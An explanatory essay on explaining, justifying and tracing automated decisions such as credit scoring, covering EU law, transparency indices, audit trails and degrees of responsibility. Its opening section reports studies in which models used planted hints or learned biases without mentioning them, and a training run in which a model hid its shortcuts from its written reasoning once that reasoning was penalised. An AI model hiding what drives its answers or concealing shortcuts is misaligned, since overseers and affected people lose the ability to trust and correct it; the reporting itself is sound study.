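Researchers can test for this by planting an influence. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the study, reports that the models frequently left it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used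 about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, about 39%.

These models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The hints were also simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. A harder task may force a model to write out more of its reasoning, which would make the important influences harder to omit.

*Do models say what they learn?* describes a smaller experiment, which trained a chat model to approve or refuse loan applicants according to a simple bias, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either as a factor in its reasoning. The researchers describe the work as incomplete, and the model, with 7 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Still, an applicant who read its reasoning would usually not have learned the real reason for a refusal.

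Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

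The fall of 61% looks like an improvement to anyone who judges the model by its reasoning. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A lender that trained its model never to mention nationality would face the same problem, because the model could still use nationality without mentioning it.

### Whether the decision was justified

Suppose the lender returns to its three-weight formula, so the explanation is certainly faithful. The applicant asks why the score was only 3, and the lender shows the sum. The applicant then asks why two years at an address earned only 2 points, and the lender points to the weight of 1. When the applicant asks where that weight came from, the software company replies that people who had lived longer at one address repaid more often.

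Each answer is true, but none shows that years at an address should count. Suppose that 90% of past borrowers with at least four years at their address repaid, compared with 80% of those who had moved more recently. Time at an address then helps predict repayment. But marking down every recent mover because 20 in 100 would not repay also penalizes the 80 who would, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

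Martens and colleagues make a related distinction between "why did the system deny me credit", which is about the model, and "why am I not credit-worthy", which is about the applicant's finances. Even a good answer to the second question wouldn't settle whether a lender may use that information.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can understand its rules, and nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but not why they should work. Explanations help with inscrutability, and the usual hope is that people will then use intuition to judge whether the rules are reasonable.

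Most people can see why a missed payment might matter to a loan decision, but intuition is less useful for judging a rule based on the hour at which someone applied. Selbst and Barocas point out that people value machine learning because it can find relationships they would not have guessed, so a strange rule may be a good one. A familiar rule may also be bad if its plausibility keeps people from examining its effects. For example, years at an address sounds like a sign of stability, which could stop a reviewer from asking how the rule affects seasonal workers.

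They conclude that people who want to know why the rules are what they are need an account of how the model was developed, not just an explanation of the model. For example, the software company had to decide what counted as a good loan. It might have chosen "no late instalment in the first year" over "repaid in full by the end". Seasonal workers who paid late every winter and caught up every summer would then have counted as failures in the data. The weights would reflect this choice, but nobody could discover the choice by reading the weights.

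Henin and Le Métayer (2021), in *Beyond explainability*, argue that high-stakes systems should be justifiable and contestable as well as explainable. An explanation describes the system, whereas a justification appeals to a norm outside it, such as a law or an agreed policy. People contest a decision by giving reasons why it fails to meet such a norm. The lender therefore can't answer a complaint about the address rule by describing the rule in more detail.

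Which norms apply depends on the decision. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) examine whether a credit check is lawful under consumer credit, discrimination and data protection law, and whether it might be an AI practice prohibited by EU law. They treat these questions separately from a person's right to an explanation.

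An explanation can come close to a justification. If a law fixed the weights and the threshold, a lender could prove that it had to refuse an applicant by showing the correct sum, although the law might still be unfair. An explanation can also be enough to show that a decision was wrong. If the formula took off 2 points for being a woman, the applicant would need very little further argument. Using an explanation to show that a decision was right is much harder, because someone has to rule out everything the explanation doesn't cover.

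### A phone contract for €10 a month

An explanation of one result is also little evidence of how an organisation behaved. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the signal that rewards a model in training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. Nobody could have learned of the error by asking one of the models to explain an answer. The exposure doesn't prove that the models' reasoning became less faithful.

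A dispute in Austria shows what the law can add. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to which she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company had told CK that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how the company had reached her score.

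CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling. She challenged the refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth and address
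- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her. She had good reason to check, because the company's information showed that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the explanation was false and asked the EU's highest court what the General Data Protection Regulation required.

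### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. This is part of their right under Article 15(1)(h) to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.

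The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet used one method for the operator and described another to CK, it has not explained the assessment, even if its letter was clear. The Court of Justice says CK can use her right of access to obtain the credit profile that the operator received. If the result in that profile differs from the one she was given, the company must also explain how it reached the result in the profile.

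Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller also can't avoid the duty to explain by saying that its system is too complicated. The Court suggests that a counterfactual explanation may be enough, which tells someone how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A counterfactual is easier for CK to understand than the expert's list, but it contains less information, and a statistician working for her might still want the formula. The judgment holds only that sending the formula is not enough to fulfil the duty, so it doesn't prevent a court from also ordering disclosure of the formula.

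The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's comparison list.

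Dun & Bradstreet therefore can't decide for itself what is too secret to explain. This improves accountability, because a forum can examine the information even if CK never sees it. But she has to depend on that forum's competence, and the Vienna court had already needed an expert.

The judgment doesn't establish that CK was creditworthy or that equal weighting was a sensible way to score her, and it doesn't decide whether Dun & Bradstreet misled her. The Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the Court interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute.

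### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice had already read this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet as well as from the phone operator.

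The GDPR right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) does not cover a decision that a person really makes. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that this person must have the training and authority to depart from the system's proposal. If a loan officer has that training and authority and reviews each application properly, the applicant may have no right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to reach further. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Wendehorst and Dorffner think the article covers, in principle, any use of the output that could substantially influence a decision, even one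 that a person makes.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
| Human involvement | A person must not have played a real part in the decision | A person may have taken the decision, using the system's output |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
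| Start date | May 2018 | August 2026, but probably not yet for existing systems |

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant refused automatically would use the GDPR. Neither provision requires the lender to show that the decision was right. An applicant refused by a loan officer could still use Article 86 to learn something that an explanation of the score would not include, such as whether the officer considered anything else.

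### Whether the 2026 amendment moved Article 86

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted by the European Parliament and Council, came into force six days before most of the Act was due to apply. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing systems, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

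Under the new dates in Article 113, the requirements for high-risk systems in listed areas, including credit, employment and education, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

The postponement does not change the starting date of Article 86, which remains 2 August 2026. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems, set requirements for them and impose duties on providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under "Remedies". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the starting date for everything that Article 113 doesn't list separately, and Article 113 doesn't list Article 86. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, gave the same date before the amendment.

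But the amendment probably delayed most of its effects, because it also changed Article 111(2), the rule for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before a cut-off date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" includes deployers, and the rule refers to the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter. The amendment moved the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to the date on which Chapter III applies, which for credit scoring most naturally means 2 December 2027.

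Suppose the software company launched its scoring system in October 2026. Under the old cut-off, Article 86 would have covered the lender's refusals from the start. Under the new cut-off, the scoring system counts as an older one, and the lender owes no explanation under Article 86 unless the design changes significantly in or after December 2027. On this reading, no private lender owes an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

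The wording favours the lender, but a court might read the rule more narrowly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls it a grace period, and a lender doesn't need time to redesign its system just to write an applicant a letter. The phrase "date of application of Chapter III" is also imprecise, because another section of that chapter has applied since August 2025.

Two problems would remain even if the applicant won that argument. First, Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, and the provision that classifies them is among those postponed. The lender could therefore argue that no system is high-risk yet, although the applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies these systems by reference to the Act's list. Second, Article 26(11)'s duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them has also been postponed, to December 2027. Until then,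 an applicant might have a right to ask about a system without knowing that the lender uses one.

If a loan officer genuinely reviews the score and refuses an applicant today, the applicant may therefore have no right to an explanation under either law.

### Contesting a decision with a limited explanation

An explanation can be useful without establishing everything. The Court of Justice says that the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. People often need very little information to do that. The invented applicant can say, "I never missed that payment, and here is a letter from my bank," without knowing how the software company chose its weights.

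A complaint can also uncover information that the explanation left out. If the applicant objects to the address rule, a regulator can ask the lender for its refusal rates for seasonal workers, which no applicant could collect alone. For the applicant to make that objection, the explanation only has to show that the address affected the decision.

This is a good reply, but it depends on the explanation being true and covering the point in dispute. Suppose the lender uses the neural network that requires both a clean payment record and four years at an address, but mentions only the missed payment in its letter. The applicant spends three weeks getting the record corrected and applies again, and the lender refuses again because of the address. The letter was accurate about the missed payment, but because it left out the address requirement, the applicant contested the wrong thing.

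CK was in a worse position because she had nothing to contest in the information she received, which described her credit standing as very good. She made progress only because an authority and two courts were willing to look beyond that information, and even then more than five years passed between the first court ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg.

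## Transparency and how the terms are ordered

An explanation is only part of the information that someone like CK might need. Transparency is the availability of relevant information about a system and the organisation behind it, whether or not anyone has turned that information into an explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues say it can simply mean making information available "as-is", and that it often takes further work to make this raw information intelligible.

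Suppose the software company publishes the code and every parameter of its neural network. This makes the model very transparent, but a refused applicant who downloads it all still can't tell why the lender said no.

Even an expert can learn less from a scoring model's source code than one might expect, because the model's weights also depend on the past loans in its training data. Williams and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors as saying that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Disclosure may be unnecessary because an outsider can submit pairs of applications that differ in one fact and compare the scores.

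A good explanation can also come from a secretive organisation. Suppose the lender goes back to its three-weight formula and sends the applicant the sum and all three counterfactuals. Six months earlier, an internal test showed that the address rule turns away seasonal workers who would have repaid, and a manager kept the rule because it was profitable. The applicant understands the refusal but doesn't know about the test or the manager's decision.

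Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) say that many people consider post hoc explanations too problematic to tackle the root cause of bias. They want organisations to document their input data, and the reasoning behind a system's design, as part of the "logic involved" in a decision. With a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was put together, an expert could see that the software company's past loans included few seasonal workers and tell the applicant what that means. The GDPR probably doesn't go this far. The Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data, which doesn't obviously include how a company chose its training data.

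### Information that people have to ask for

Williams and colleagues distinguish between information that an organisation has to provide unprompted ("push") and information that people have to seek ("pull"). The lender pushes information when it states on the loan form that a computer will score the application, and the applicant pulls information by asking which payment the lender thinks they missed.

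They put transparency on the push side, because the information should be there from the start. Explainability involves both push and pull, since an organisation should offer explanations and people will also ask for more specific ones. Auditability is on the pull side, because it lets examiners look for what they need.

The distinction affects who chooses the subject. A lender that decides what to publish could produce 40 pages about data security and leave out its refusal rates. A regulator could ask for the refusal rates directly. The correspondence about the Medicare breach, for example, became public because a senator requested it. However, people have to know enough to ask for pulled information.

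Transparency seems to fit only partly on the push side. Williams and colleagues themselves count access to documents as a feature of transparency in democracies, and people usually have to request documents. The GDPR also uses both routes for the same "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide it unprompted, while Article 15 lets a person request it. The labels therefore fit particular duties better than whole concepts.

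The two routes can also produce different information. When the applicant fills in the form, the lender has no score yet, so it can only describe how scoring works in general. If the applicant asks after the refusal, the lender can explain what happened in this case.

### Which term includes which

Writers disagree about whether explainability is part of transparency or the other way round. They also have to decide where to place traceability, the ability to reconstruct which data, model versions and people led to a result. Beaudouin and colleagues contrast their own ordering with those of the European Commission's expert group and Waltl and Vogl's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

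| Whose ordering | How the terms fit together |
|---|---|
| Beaudouin and colleagues | Explainability is part of transparency, which contributes to traceability, then auditability and finally accountability |
| The Commission's expert group | Transparency includes traceability, explainability and communication with the people concerned |
| Waltl and Vogl | Explainability includes transparency and interpretability |
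| Williams and colleagues | Transparency comes first, followed by interpretability, explainability, auditability and accountability, while traceability supplies the evidence throughout |

Beaudouin and colleagues call explainability "an input to accountability", which seems right, since an explanation can help a forum judge what an organisation did but can't replace the forum. It is less clear that explainability is part of transparency in their sense. If transparency can mean releasing raw information, the two overlap but neither contains the other, since a lender can release the information without explaining a refusal, or explain the refusal without releasing the information.

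The later steps in their chain don't always happen in that order either. A lender can't disclose records it never kept, so traceability sometimes has to come before transparency. An auditor may examine records that the public never sees, as a court can when a company like Dun & Bradstreet claims trade secrecy. These cases don't refute Beaudouin and colleagues, who say only that each step contributes to the next, but the diagram could mislead someone who reads it as a list of stages.

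Waltl and Vogl approach the subject from the design of machine learning systems. They distinguish the transparency of the whole process, including data collection and settings, from the transparency of the model and of a single result. Their ordering makes sense for a developer, because all three help to explain a decision. Among common types of model, they give decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, the top rating on all three. They give neural networks the lowest rating for the model and for a single result. But the type of model can't determine how transparent the whole process is, because the software company could use a decision tree and still refuse to say where its loan records came from.

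Beaudouin and colleagues think these differences matter only as a sign that nobody agrees on the terms. That is true for most research papers, but the choice of term matters more when a legislature makes one of them a legal duty.

Suppose the lender publishes its formula, data sources and yearly statistics, but ignores the applicant's letter asking for an explanation. If the law contains only a general duty to be transparent, the lender can point to what it has published, and the regulator has to decide how much the unanswered letter counts against the lender. If the law makes explaining a decision on request a separate duty, ignoring the letter is a breach by itself.

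EU law already separates some of these duties. The AI Act, for example, separates the duty to tell people about a high-risk system from the duty to explain a decision on request, so the EU could postpone the first without changing when the second starts. According to an interview published by the consultancy statworx, the Consumer Credit Directive also lets consumers demand a clear explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

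A law can also define transparency more strictly than Beaudouin and colleagues do. Under Recital 39 of the GDPR, information about the use of personal data must be easy to understand as well as easy to access. A lender that sent the applicant a file of raw parameters would be transparent in the "as-is" sense but would not meet the GDPR's principle.

### Disclosure without an audience

People who call for transparency often assume that seeing inside a system lets people understand it, and that understanding it lets them control it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) doubt both assumptions and list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal.

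Several limitations of transparency concern understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers could not say precisely where such errors arose, even though they had complete access to their systems. An organisation can also hide something by disclosing too much, for instance by printing out every record so that an investigator has to search hundreds of reams of paper. Systems also change over time. If the software company retrains its model every month, the code and data it published in January may do little to explain a refusal in June.

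Other limitations concern power. Transparency often works by shaming an organisation, which fails if the organisation doesn't care or is powerful enough to ignore the criticism. Transparency also puts a burden on individuals. A refused loan applicant would have to find the information, interpret it and compare it with what other lenders disclose, probably while looking for another loan.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a "critical audience". They say that an organisation that shared all its documents, procedures and code would still not be transparent if the relevant audience didn't understand them. This is partly because they define transparency to include understanding. If transparency meant only availability, the organisation would be transparent, but the audience still couldn't use what it had shared.

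However, an audience can form after the information appears. A consumer group might study refusal rates that a lender published three years earlier, when nobody was interested. Publication can therefore be worthwhile without an immediate audience, but it changes little until people can understand the figures and put pressure on the lender. That might take a statistician at the consumer group and a regulator that can order the lender to drop the address rule.

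More disclosure can also do harm. Publishing the past loans could expose the borrowers' finances, and Kemper and Kolkman cite work suggesting that full access to code may help people abuse a system. These risks are good reasons to give some information only to a regulator or auditor, but weaker reasons to withhold it from everyone.

### What AI companies disclose

The best evidence on current practice comes from a yearly study of companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

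The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. For another six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning an average of 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model,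 so outsiders can't tell how much a good result comes from the model having seen the questions before.

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the study. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers made several others stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the study, and they scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

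There is still good evidence that some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the study's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies had no duty to answer the researchers, and one that declined told them its team was too busy.

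Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary by the research team, attributes the results mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, but incentives probably matter more than the summary suggests. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may expect more information than consumers do, and Wan and colleagues recognise that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data.

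A high score also doesn't mean that a company behaves well. One indicator covers whether companies disclose how they pay the people who produce training data, where those people live and what protections they have. A company could earn that point by truthfully reporting low pay and weak protections. A forum can use the score to see where it has information, but it still has to judge that information.

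The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and it covers models that have since been overtaken, such as OpenAI's o3. Newer evidence suggests that information about training data remains hard to find, even for models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can run these models and inspect every parameter, but they can't tell from the release how the developer selected and prepared the training data.

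## Tracing a result to its causes and to the people responsible

A company can publish a lot about how it built a model and still be unable to identify which version produced a particular result. This is a failure of traceability. The international software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between things such as requirements, parts of a system and tests. A security control from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term to mean the ability to follow an action back to the party on whose behalf someone took it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes both definitions and a third, under which each part of a product establishes "its reason for existing".

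Joshua Kroll sets a similarly high standard in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). For him, traceability requires a record of what a system did mechanically, but people must also be able to establish how and for what purpose it was created, and why it behaves as it does.

To trace the invented loan refusal, the lender and the software company would need to keep at least the following:

| Part of the record | In the loan refusal | Question it helps to answer |
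|---|---|---|
| Inputs | €2,000 a month, one missed payment, two years at the address | Did the lender score the right facts? |
| Source of each input | The bank that reported the missed payment, and the date | Who made the mistake if the applicant never missed one? |
| Model version | The weights 2, −3 and 1, and the past loans behind them | Did the lender run the formula it was supposed to run? |
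| Threshold | 5 points | Did the lender apply the same threshold to everyone that day? |
| Approvals | Who approved the data, weights and threshold, and when | Who has to answer for each choice? |
| Human override | What the loan officer saw, and whether they changed the result | Did a person really make the decision? |

The version matters because different versions can give the same applicant different results. Suppose version 7 of the formula took off 1 point for a missed payment and version 8 takes off 3. Under version 7 the applicant would have scored 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, and the lender would have approved the loan. A letter that shows the version 8 calculation may be faithful, but it doesn't prove that anyone had approved version 8 by the day of the refusal.

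### How an audit trail works

These facts are often scattered across an organisation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice and later learns that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income. The bank needs to know which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved it, but the answers are spread over configuration files, engineering logs and email threads.

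The proposed solution is an audit trail, a chronological record that covers a model from its training data to its daily use. Small pieces of code called emitters are added to the tools engineers already use. When someone starts training a model, tests it or deploys it, an emitter records the event, the time and who or what triggered it.

Each event also includes identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, which link the events together. An investigator who knows which deployment answered the customer can look up the model version it ran, and then that version's training data and tests.

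Emitters can't capture human judgement, so people enter their own decisions in the same record. They can log an approval, a waiver of a normal control, or a formal statement, for example that the company has a licence for its data. Each entry includes the name of the person who decided, the reason and what the decision covers.

To make tampering visible, the system gives each event a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the event's contents. Changing even one character of the contents produces a different fingerprint. The fingerprint of event *n* also depends on the one before it:

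*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the content of the event and *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint. The first event has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed value.

Suppose a manager approved version 8 on 5 March, four days after it went live, and someone later changes the recorded date to 28 February. The event no longer matches its fingerprint. If the forger replaces that fingerprint too, the next event no longer matches its own, which depends on the old one. An auditor's program can recompute the whole chain and report the first mismatch.

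A forger who controls the entire log could recompute every later fingerprint, or delete the newest events, and the chain would still pass verification. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures or storing fingerprints with an outside timestamping service as options for stronger deployments. But an outside copy seems essential if a regulator has reason to distrust the company that keeps the log.

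A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed format for recording the reasoning behind AI agents' decisions, has the same limit because its automatic checks verify "field consistency, not field truth". If the bank reported a missed payment that never happened, the lender's trail will still contain the error.

If the software company doesn't want the lender to see its training data, it can give the lender a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the model's fingerprint. An auditor can then check that the two logs concern the same model without seeing the data.

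Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that this takes little extra code. They leave to future studies whether auditors use such trails and whether developers behave differently when one exists.

### The logging duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires much less. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 19 gives providers a matching duty to keep logs. These requirements apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

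*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that the Act sets no minimum content for a credit-scoring log. Article 12 sets minimum content only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance. The software company can therefore choose how much detail to log, as long as the logs serve the article's purposes. Those purposes concern how the system behaves in general, so a log could plausibly satisfy them without identifying the bank that reported the missed payment.

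Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but logs must be kept for only at least six months. An applicant who complains after eight months might find a full description of how the system works but no record of their own case. Some lenders will have to keep logs for longer, because financial institutions handle them under the record-keeping rules of financial services law. But Mahale notes that those rules were not designed for tracing a decision to its causes.

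A technical standard could fill the gap. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, to write one on logging, but its specification is 32 words long and refers back to Article 12. The resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. Drafts at that stage are not public, so the standard may still turn out to require more than the Act does.

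### Degrees of responsibility

Even a perfect audit trail only establishes the order of events. As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that one event caused another, and people still have to judge who was responsible.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to quantify part of that judgement. Under a common test, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when there were more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, the candidate would still have won without any one of those votes, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

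Chockler and Halpern let the analyst change other things first. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this factor. Its degree of responsibility is then

1/(*k* + 1),

or 0 if the factor isn't a cause at all. In the 11–0 election, five other people have to switch sides before one more vote can decide the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election each of the winner's voters has degree 1.

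Suppose the lender replaces its score with three checks, on payments, income and address, and refuses a loan if at least two of them flag a problem.

- If all three checks flag the applicant, clearing the payment flag still leaves two, and the lender still refuses. One other flag has to go before the payment check decides the outcome, so *k* = 1 and its degree is 1/2. The other two checks also have degree 1/2.
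- If only the payment and income checks flag the applicant, clearing either one leads to an approval. Both have *k* = 0 and degree 1, while the address check has degree 0.

If an applicant's missed payment was a recording error, correcting the error secures the loan in the second case but not in the first.

The degrees add up to 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so a court couldn't use them directly as shares of the compensation. They also shrink as a lender adds checks. If 11 checks all flagged an applicant and two flags were still enough for a refusal, each check would have a degree of only 1/10. By adding checks, a lender could make every part of its system look almost irrelevant, even though its decision to use the system mattered as much as before.

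The calculation includes people only if the analyst adds them. For example, somebody at the lender chose the "two out of three" rule. If the analyst includes that choice, with "all three" as the alternative, the choice gets degree 1 when two checks flag the applicant and 1/2 when all three do.

The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst may imagine. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the analyst may imagine Billy's throw missing, but 1/2 if the analyst must treat his aim as perfect.

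Chockler and Halpern's measure does match some ordinary judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes an experiment in which the measure predicted how people assign responsibility to members of a group better than two simpler models did. This is evidence of how people judge, but courts may or may not be right to judge the same way.

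### Blame and what a person knew

The degree of responsibility is calculated as if all the facts were known, but people act without knowing all of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected their action to have, given what they knew before acting. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

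Suppose an employee at the lender submits the payment flag without knowing what the other two checks will find. The employee thinks there is a 50% chance that both will flag the applicant, a 30% chance that exactly one will, and a 20% chance that neither will. The payment flag would have degree 1/2, 1 or 0 in these cases, so the employee's degree of blame for a refusal is

0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55.

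This gives the knowledge condition for responsibility a precise form, but somebody still has to decide whose knowledge counts. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by what the doctor actually knew, the doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, and by that standard the degree of blame is much higher.

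The degree of blame also doesn't reflect any standard of conduct. The employee's degree of blame is 0.55 whether the missed payment was real and carefully checked or a careless mistake. Chockler and Halpern accept that their definitions are not enough for moral judgement, which also depends on things such as people's intentions and what else they could have done.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) makes those alternatives part of the definition of responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome only if their action caused it and they believed they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers revises two earlier accounts of what "avoided" should mean.

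Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person could have made it less likely. Suppose two loan officers both sign a refusal that needs only one signature, and each is certain that the other will sign. On this view, neither officer is responsible, because neither could have made the refusal less likely. Beckers finds this conclusion unacceptable.

Braham and van Hees ask instead whether the person could have made it less likely that their own action would cause the outcome. In Beckers's counterexample, an assassin thinks that a partner has a 60% chance of setting off a bomb. The assassin flips a second switch, which makes the explosion certain. The bomb is wired so that this also lowers the chance that the assassin's choice will be a cause, from 60% to 40%. On Braham and van Hees's account, the assassin is therefore not responsible.

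Beckers gives priority to the chance of the outcome and uses the chance of being a cause as a tiebreaker. The assassin is responsible for making the explosion more likely. The two loan officers are also responsible, because each could have declined to sign and so avoided being a cause, without making the loan more likely to be refused.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the amount by which an action raised the chance of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which it raised the chance of being a cause. An officer who was certain that the other would sign has degree 0 + α. An officer who thought the chance was only 10% has degree 0.9 + α. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give both officers 1/2, whatever they believed. Beckers's version fits the intuition that the officer who doubted the other would sign did more, but it leaves the size of α open.

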